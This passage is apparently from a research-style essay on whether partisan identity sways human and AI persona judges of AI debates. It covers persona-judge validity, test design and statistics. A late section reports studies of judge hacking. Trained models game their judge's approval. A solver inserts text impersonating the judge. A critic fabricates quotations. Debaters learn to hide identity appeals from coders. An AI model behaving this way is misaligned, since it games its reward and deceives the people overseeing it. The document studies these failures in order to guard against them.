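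Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, such as Robert's 0.6. They argue that weighing the merits should bring people closer to theirs, but an experiment can show only that people's attitudes changed. If the briefing left out the effect of fuel prices on haulage firms, Robert might end the weekend further from his full-consideration attitude than he started.

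Political identity can also shape deliberation. Robert may pay more attention to the expert who seems to share his politics, or use the extra time to find better arguments for his party's position. The panel isn't a neutral standard if political loyalties influence its members' judgments.

The panel can still serve as the standard if identity affects it less than it affects the quick judges. Suppose party loyalty pulls quick judges away from the reflective verdict on 20 questions in 100, and pulls the panel away on 5 of those 20. If nobody makes any other mistakes, the quick verdicts match the panel's 85% of the time. The test detects 15 of the 20 identity-driven verdicts and misses the 5 that the panel shares, so it understates the problem without producing false positives.

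If deliberation strengthens loyalty, the comparison is unreliable. Suppose a like-minded panel gets the same 20 questions wrong as the quick judges, plus 10 more. The quick judges agree with this panel 90% of the time, more often than with the better panel, and they are right every time they disagree with it.

An experimenter therefore has to use the earlier tests to check whether deliberation reduces the influence of identity. Some panels could consider the left-wing governor who withheld documents, and others the right-wing governor. If quick judges show a double standard of 25 points and the panels show one of 10, the panels are the better guide on that kind of question. If the panels also show a double standard of 25 points, their verdicts may be better informed but are no less partisan.

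## Whether AI models can stand in for partisan human judges

Most of these tests need far more verdicts than a deliberating panel could supply. Detecting a 10-point change in the ideology gap takes about 3,100 judges. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues spent an average of 11 minutes on a debate. At that pace, 3,100 judges assessing one debate each would take a total of nearly 570 hours. At about £17 an hour, the rate Carro and colleagues paid debate judges, the verdicts would cost nearly £10,000. Persona judges could produce them in a day for much less.

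Persona judges also seem to allow the comparison that the definition of an identity-driven verdict requires. An experimenter can't switch Robert's party, but can change one word in a persona judge's instructions and run the same debate again. That word may affect more than the judge's attachment to a party, because a model told to be a conservative will probably also adopt the beliefs and values that usually go with the label. The experimenter would have to specify those beliefs and values separately and keep them fixed while switching the party.

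Even then, the result is about a model, and it applies to people only if persona judges react as people do. One experiment has compared their verdicts on AI debates. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from surveys, social media posts and simulations.

### Agreement with human verdicts

Rahman and colleagues had their GPT-4o persona judges read the same debates and consultancies as the people they imitated. They also ran GPT-4o without personas. The table shows how often the model's verdicts matched the human ones.

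| | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 70.4% | 64.8% |

Personas brought the model closer to people in consultancy but not in debate, where the small drop could be due to chance. Perhaps a judge's profile matters more when the judge must decide whether to believe a single adviser.

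Rahman and colleagues compare these rates with 50%, but two judges who are usually right will agree more often than that even if their mistakes have nothing in common. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and persona judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't know the persona. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

(0.701 × 0.773) + (0.299 × 0.227) = 61%

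of claims. The actual figure was only 5 points higher. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, so the same calculation gives 58%, and its actual agreement was 10 points higher. By this measure, personas made the model less like the people it was imitating. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the accuracy figures apply to the same runs as the agreement rates.

Rahman and colleagues see the persona judges' higher accuracy as promising for supervising AI, but a model that stands in for people should also make the mistakes that people make.

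It would help to know how often two people with the same profile agree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) offers a comparison from outside debate, in which 288 people and GPT-5-mini judged arguments about banning single-use plastics. The model matched the majority of people 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If about 67% of people preferred the same argument in every comparison, pairs would agree 56% of the time, and the model would agree with a randomly chosen person about 58% of the time, about as often as another person would.

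That result is good for the participants as a whole, but it may not hold within each party. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues in which personas built from survey data gave realistic answers on average, but each partisan group of personas was more partisan than its real counterpart.

### Models without personas

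A model with no assigned politics may show too little motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the texts and questions from four published experiments, which had 8,558 participants in total. One was the energy-law experiment on party endorsements, and the others covered subjects such as fracking, immigration and tax cuts.

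For each experiment, Pate and colleagues measured whether the conditions that raised people's support also raised each model's. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model and the people rank every pair of conditions the same way and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite ways. No model had a strong positive correlation with people in any experiment. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and the same model scored −0.26 in the experiment on oil drilling and immigration.

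Models without an assigned party unsurprisingly failed to imitate party loyalty, so Pate and colleagues gave some of them profiles matching the participants in the fracking experiment, including their party and how strongly they identified with it. Every correlation was still below 0.24, but with only 12 conditions, that experiment could have missed a moderate resemblance. They also cite a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues that found human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas, so the effect of a persona may depend on the task. All ten models that Pate and colleagues tested are older or smaller than the current leading models, which may behave differently.

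Missing answers were another problem. Only three models answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to analyse all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers to calculate a correlation in any of them. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer mainly when the instructions encouraged party loyalty, and those are the cases an experimenter would most want to see. Asking models for their reasons produced more answers, but the answers were no more like people's.

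The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the two experiments that measured both, the correlation across conditions was 0.79 and 0.90 for people. For models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. If the same is true in debates, a model's verdict may be a less reliable sign than a person's of which debater the judge rated higher.

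### Models with partisan personas

Assigning a model a party can cause the opposite error, making it answer like a caricature of a partisan. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single phrase can change a model's answers. They told six small open-weight models to answer as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse each message. Half the messages used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

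| Message | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet without these techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweet with one of them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News text without these techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News text with one of them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.51 |

The two partisan personas rated ordinary tweets almost identically but were a full point apart on the manipulative ones. The gap was smaller for news. The tweets were about the war in Ukraine, and those with slogans may also have taken different positions from those without, so the slogans may not explain the whole gap. Antelmi and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show whether the personas exaggerated a difference between real partisans. A conservative persona judging a debate might reward an appeal to identity that would not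 persuade a real conservative.

Michailidis and colleagues turned respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey into personas, with statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and "You hate Donald Trump". They asked the personas to rate each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the personas' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than the gap among the respondents. Every Democratic and Republican persona also described people in the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

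Removing the statements about what each persona loved and hated eliminated the 15-point excess. But the personas still attributed nearly all the bad traits to the other party and, in a simulated social network, followed almost nobody from it. Removing their party and past vote as well made the network more realistic but made the gap in party ratings too small. No version matched all the human benchmarks.

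Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this happens because a survey records what people think about a topic but not how much they care. Robert might tell a pollster that he dislikes an environmental group and not think about it again for a year. In a persona, that answer becomes an instruction that applies all the time. Adding an unrelated interest, a love or hatred of soccer, did not make the personas less partisan.

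Assigned beliefs can also be too rigid. Before Carro and colleagues' debates, people's answers about a specific claim were consistent with their general belief about the topic 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models told what to believe. Debate also helped people but not most of the weaker models, so persona judges could mislead an experimenter about whether debate works. One reason may be that the models had already learned many of the answers, and telling a model to judge as a haulage boss doesn't remove what it has learned about carbon taxes.

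### Why exaggeration is hard to correct

If personas always doubled a human effect, an experimenter could halve the result. But a caricature can also hide an effect. Suppose the test that removes identity cues gives these ideology gaps:

| Judges | Original debate | Stripped debate | Effect of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 points | 28 points | 12 points |
| Personas with a party, past vote, loves and hates | 96 points | 94 points | 2 points |
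| Personas with a party only | 70 points | 40 points | 30 points |

The detailed personas vote for their party's side whatever the transcript contains, so removing the cues hardly changes their votes. The simpler personas rely on the cues more than people do. Without the first row, an experimenter couldn't tell which set of personas to trust, or whether to adjust its result up or down.

The errors may also differ between parties. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. A persona study could therefore report that conservatives are more biased judges when the difference came from the model.

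### Where persona judges are useful

Persona judges are useful in pilot studies, where they can reveal that a question is ambiguous, that one debater wins every time, or that the software has swapped two labels. Researchers shouldn't use them to choose the sample size, since the effects they show may be much larger or smaller than those among human judges.

AI models given a partisan persona are also useful for detecting whether a debater tailors its arguments to the judge's politics. This test measures what the debater writes, so the judge only has to appear right-wing or left-wing to the debater, and a persona judge can ask the same question under either identity. Testing whether the tailored arguments persuade real conservatives still requires conservative human judges.

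The case for using AI models as judges is strongest when the study is about automated judging itself. If a developer uses a model's verdicts to train debaters, that model's bias matters whether or not it judges as a person would. Some people already ask models to settle political arguments. Elbouanani and colleagues describe an analysis of 41,735 exchanges with Grok on X, in which Grok mostly supplied information but also arbitrated disputes. Their own finding that models accept left-wing speakers' arguments more readily is therefore worrying even if no human judge shares that tendency.

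### Checking persona judges against people

To make any claim about people, the experimenter needs human verdicts from both parties on a random sample of the same debates. Besides measuring overall agreement between persona judges and people, the experimenter should check whether the change under test, such as removing the cues, moves both by similar amounts within each party. The spread of verdicts should also match. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares models with each demographic group's whole distribution of judgments instead of its average. If 70% of right-leaning people oppose the carbon tax, about 70 of 100 right-leaning personas should oppose it, rather than all 100.

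The comparison should cover several models and several ways of writing the persona. Michailidis and colleagues recommend publishing the exact wording and testing what each part of it does. They cite Ye and colleagues, who found that writing personas as prose instead of a bullet list changed the cooperation rate of simulated people by up to 76 percentage points. A plain description, such as the "ordinary American" that Törnberg and Schimmel tried, is a useful control. The experimenter should also report how often each model declined to answer in each condition.

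Validating the AI judges this way can cost as much as the human experiment they were meant to replace. Confirming that people show the 12-point effect of identity cues would take about 1,900 human judges. Using AI judges saves money only if the experimenter can reuse the validation result for many similar debates.

The alternative is to keep some human judges in every study and use persona verdicts to make the estimate more precise. With the best weighting and unlimited persona verdicts, the share of human judges saved is at most the square of the correlation between persona and human verdicts. If verdicts split evenly, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The 66.1% agreement in the COVID-19 debates gives

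(2 × 0.661 − 1)² = 0.10

so persona judges would replace about one human judge in ten. At 90% agreement, they would replace nearly two-thirds. But people may disagree too much for any model to get that far. In the study of plastics arguments, even a model that always chose the majority's answer would agree with a given person only about 67% of the time, which would save about 12% of the judges.

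## Reading the tests together and the limits they share

Each test's result has more than one possible explanation, whether the judges are people or models, so an experimenter has to read the results together. The combined example below uses invented figures. The evidence on the tests' shared limits comes from political science and from studies of AI judges, mostly on questions with known answers. None of it comes from AI debates on party issues.

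### Invented results for the carbon-tax debate

Suppose an experimenter runs six tests on the carbon-tax debate. The mirrored question is whether a governor may introduce the tax without a legislative vote, and its two versions differ only in the governor's party. The table shows three possible sets of results in percentage points, and the column headings give the best interpretation of each.

| | Values | Identity | Unclear |
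|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology gap after the original debate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ideology gap after the stripped debate | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| Double standard on the mirrored question | 2 | 25 | 3 |
| Votes a debater gains by knowing the judge's party | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Ideology gap a month after the original debate | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Ideology gap in a mixed panel after a weekend | 37 | 16 | 18 |

An experimenter who only compared left-leaning and right-leaning judges would find the same 40-point gap in all three cases.

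In the "Values" column, the gap barely changes when the experimenter removes the identity cues, waits a month or lets people deliberate. These judges also treat the two governors almost alike, which suggests they aren't voting out of loyalty, since a loyal judge would probably be easier on his own party's governor. Removing the cues can't rule out loyalty by itself, because Robert already knew which party supports the tax. The six tests can't distinguish values from firm prior beliefs, so the experimenter also needs the questionnaire from before the debate. If both sides gave similar probabilities that the tax would cut emissions but weighed present costs differently, values are the better explanation.

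In the "Identity" column, removing the cues cuts the gap by 22 points, and judges excuse their own side's governor. Each result could have an explanation other than party loyalty. Judges may have found useful information in the party endorsements, they may have remembered how past governors behaved, and the panel may have learned new facts. But to conclude that party loyalty had no effect, a reader would have to accept all three explanations.

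The "Unclear" column resembles the "Identity" column, except that the double standard has almost disappeared. Judges who use endorsements as a sensible guide to an unfamiliar tax would produce these results. They would disagree less without the endorsements, and still less after a weekend of learning how the tax works, but they would have no reason to favour their own governor. Judges who see the tax as a badge of party membership but care little about governors would produce the same results.

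The experimenter could explain the tax thoroughly to a random half of the judges before they read either version of the debate. If removing the cues hardly affects the gap among these judges, the other judges were probably using the endorsements as information. If removing the cues still cuts the gap by 20 points, loyalty is the more likely explanation.

### Why the tests need different weaknesses

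Suppose a test gives a positive result 60% of the time when identity causes the gap and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that identity causes the gap by 3, which raises a 50% chance to 75%. If two such tests make unrelated mistakes, two positive results multiply the odds by 9 and raise the chance to 90%. If the tests share a weakness that makes them always agree, the second result leaves the chance at 75%.

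Deleting party names from one debate and adding them to another are not independent tests, because both change what judges know about the parties' positions. If judges are using endorsements as information, both tests will give a positive result. Either is better paired with a mirrored question that states all the relevant facts than with the other.

Studies of AI judges show how little a second opinion can add. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the error when K judges vote, each with an error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

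variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the variance of their average verdict is 0.03. If they always make the same errors, it is 0.09, the same as for one judge. The best three-judge panel in the study was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more often than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an even closer overlap. On 83 items that one model had confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

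### Biases that both sides share

The ideology gap can't reveal a bias that affects left-leaning and right-leaning judges equally. Suppose Debater B says that foreign bureaucrats designed the carbon tax, and the remark lowers support from 70% to 55% among left-leaning judges and from 30% to 15% among right-leaning judges. The gap is still 40 points. The mirrored question wouldn't detect this appeal to national loyalty either, because both governors come from the same country.

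Removing the remark would show its effect on average support, so experimenters should report the average as well as the gap. But neither figure would reveal a bias that affects every version of a debate, such as a preference for confident language. Deliberation might not help, because the panel may share the bias.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows that AI judges often err in the same direction. In 14 of 20 experimental settings, at least 70% of the errors came from accepting a wrong answer, and in one set of 120 debates, all of the errors did. Two such judges could agree on every verdict and still make the same mistakes.

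Researchers could count those errors because they knew the answers. For political debates, the nearest substitute is to have debaters argue about factual claims in the same style and check whether a certain kind of argument misleads both sides. Judges from other countries might also notice an appeal to national loyalty that local judges take for granted.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

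A small, statistically non-significant fall in the ideology gap after the experimenter removes the identity cues doesn't show that the cues made no difference. With 800 judges, the 95% confidence interval around a 2-point fall would run from a 12-point rise to a 16-point fall.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Before collecting any data, the experimenter chooses a limit, such as a change of 10 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more, and another does the same for a rise. If each uses a 5% significance threshold, passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between -10 and +10 points.

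| Judges | Fall in the gap | 90% confidence interval | Within 10 points either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 points | −9.6 to 13.6 | No |
| 6,400 | 2 points | −2.1 to 6.1 | Yes |

Both studies observed the same fall, but only the larger one shows that any effect is probably smaller than 10 points. If the cues have no effect on the gap, a study needs about 3,400 judges for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point limit, and about 13,700 with a 5-point limit.

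The experimenter has to set the limit before seeing the results, because widening it to 20 points afterward would let the smaller study also pass. A sensible limit depends on how the developer will use the verdicts. One possibility is the smallest change in the gap that would alter which arguments training rewards.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims, because their human judges were about as accurate on those as on the claims they had seen debated (a difference of 0.8 points). But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so most of the 16-point benefit might not have transferred.

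### Why experimenters cannot assign political identity

Researchers cannot randomly assign Robert a different party. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) write that political scientists, including themselves, have tried and failed to find treatments that make people change parties. The treatments that researchers can randomise are tiny compared with past events that may have changed people's parties, such as the passage of the Voting Rights Act.

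In *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, Gerber, Huber and Washington (2009) strengthened people's existing attachment to a party. Before Connecticut's 2008 presidential primaries, they surveyed registered voters who belonged to no party but felt closer to one. They then sent a random half a letter explaining that only party members could vote in a party's primary. That June, those sent the letter were about 7 percentage points more likely than the others to identify with the party they had leaned towards. Their voting choices and ratings of politicians had also become more partisan, but there was little evidence that their policy opinions had.

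A verdict on a carbon tax is closer to a policy opinion than to a rating of a politician, and the later survey could easily have missed an effect of identity on policy opinions because the letter changed few people's identities. If identifying with a party changed support for the tax by 20 points, a letter that affected 7 people in 100 would change average support by only 1.4 points (0.07 × 20). Detecting a change that small in a single yes-or-no vote would take about 40,000 judges, and fewer than 500 of the leaning voters answered the survey. The letter may also have made people follow the campaign more closely, in which case identity would not explain all the changes the letter caused.

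Most experiments therefore change identity cues instead. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalyses a set of such experiments and finds that a party's endorsement of a policy raises support for it among the party's supporters and lowers it among the party's opponents. Coppock argues that this result cannot support broader claims about the effects of growing partisanship. Similarly, the 22-point fall in the "Identity" column measures the effect of the words the editor removed, not the effect of being a partisan.

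Researchers could also remind a random half of the judges of their party just before the debate. If the reminder widens the gap, thinking about party affects verdicts. If it doesn't, judges may already have had their party in mind, as many people probably would in a debate about a carbon tax.

Asking judges about their party before the experiment can remind them of it. In *Studying Identities with Experiments*, Klar, Leeper and Robison (2019) weigh that risk against the bias from asking afterwards, when the experiment may have changed the answers. They conclude that asking afterwards is often right, particularly when participants identify as women or minorities. Asking a week beforehand, as suggested earlier, would reduce both risks.

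### Averages that hide opposite changes

Carro and colleagues ran panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges. The results from the panels that did not have to reach a consensus show how an average can hide opposite changes.

| Accuracy | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the true belief | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Told the false belief | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
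| All judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

The debate pushed the groups further apart, and the discussion brought them closer together than they had been at the start, but the average shows almost no change.

Reporting results separately for each party won't always solve this problem, because members of the same party can move in opposite directions too. Suppose that reading the debate lowers support for the tax from 20% to 10% among strongly attached right-leaning judges and raises it from 40% to 50% among weakly attached ones. If the two groups are the same size, average support on the right stays at 30%. The experimenter should therefore plan in advance to compare strongly and weakly attached judges, because searching through twenty subgroups afterwards would turn up about one significant difference by chance.

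### Verdicts that pass every test

A verdict can pass all six tests and still be wrong. Suppose Debater A invents a figure for how much the tax would cut emissions and Debater B doesn't challenge it. Judges from both parties may believe the figure, apply the same standard to both governors and give the same verdict a month later. If the panel relies on the same figure, it will agree with them. The verdict would rest on a false claim even though party loyalty played no part in it.

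Laura and Robert could also both pass while giving opposite verdicts. If the question has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

Judge hacking occurs when a debater or another model learns during training to exploit a judge's errors. Tests on today's debaters may therefore not predict what happens after further training.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school maths problems, using another model's approval as the reward. There was no opposing debater. The table shows how one of these models performed on new problems before and after 150 training steps with three different judges.

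| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The weakest judge ended up accepting every answer, although almost all were wrong. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally harder to fool. But the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution by another model that was correct up to the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Wang notes that the study included no equivalence test, so small gains remain possible.

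Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that the same kind of problem can arise without training, when a model produces several answers and the judge picks the one it rates highest. Zhou calculates that the resulting gap is at most 1 minus the model's accuracy. That bound doesn't help with a question about a carbon tax, because there is no answer key for measuring accuracy.

Adding an opponent helps, at least in maths. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. Solvers that faced a critic did not learn to do this.

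But the critic, which often conceded early in training, rarely did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though both sides still used aggressive language. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

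These experiments did not involve politics, but a debater trained on partisan judges' votes is also rewarded for whatever sways them. Kenton and colleagues, who restricted their debaters with word limits, think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. They say the most critical open question is whether debate also helps with questions that have no checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

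A test may also become less reliable if developers train debaters to pass it. Suppose debaters make 100 identity appeals and coders find 80 of them. Developers then penalise the appeals that coders find. After training, the debaters make 68 appeals, and coders find 8. The coders' count has fallen by 90%, but the actual number of appeals has fallen by only about a third. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests and human judges out of training and by testing new transcripts as training continues.

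### Why the tests are still worth running

Developers who don't test their judges may unknowingly train debaters on biased verdicts. A developer who finds a double standard of 25 points can recruit equal numbers of judges from each party, hide party names or leave the topic out of training, then rerun the test to see whether the change helped. The test is useful for this even if it would miss verdicts swayed by national loyalty or an invented statistic.

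Claims have to match what the experiment measured. If an equivalence test with a 5-point limit finds no double standard, the developer can say that these judges treated these two governors alike to within 5 points. Saying that the judges are free of political bias would go far beyond the evidence and might persuade others to train on untested verdicts.
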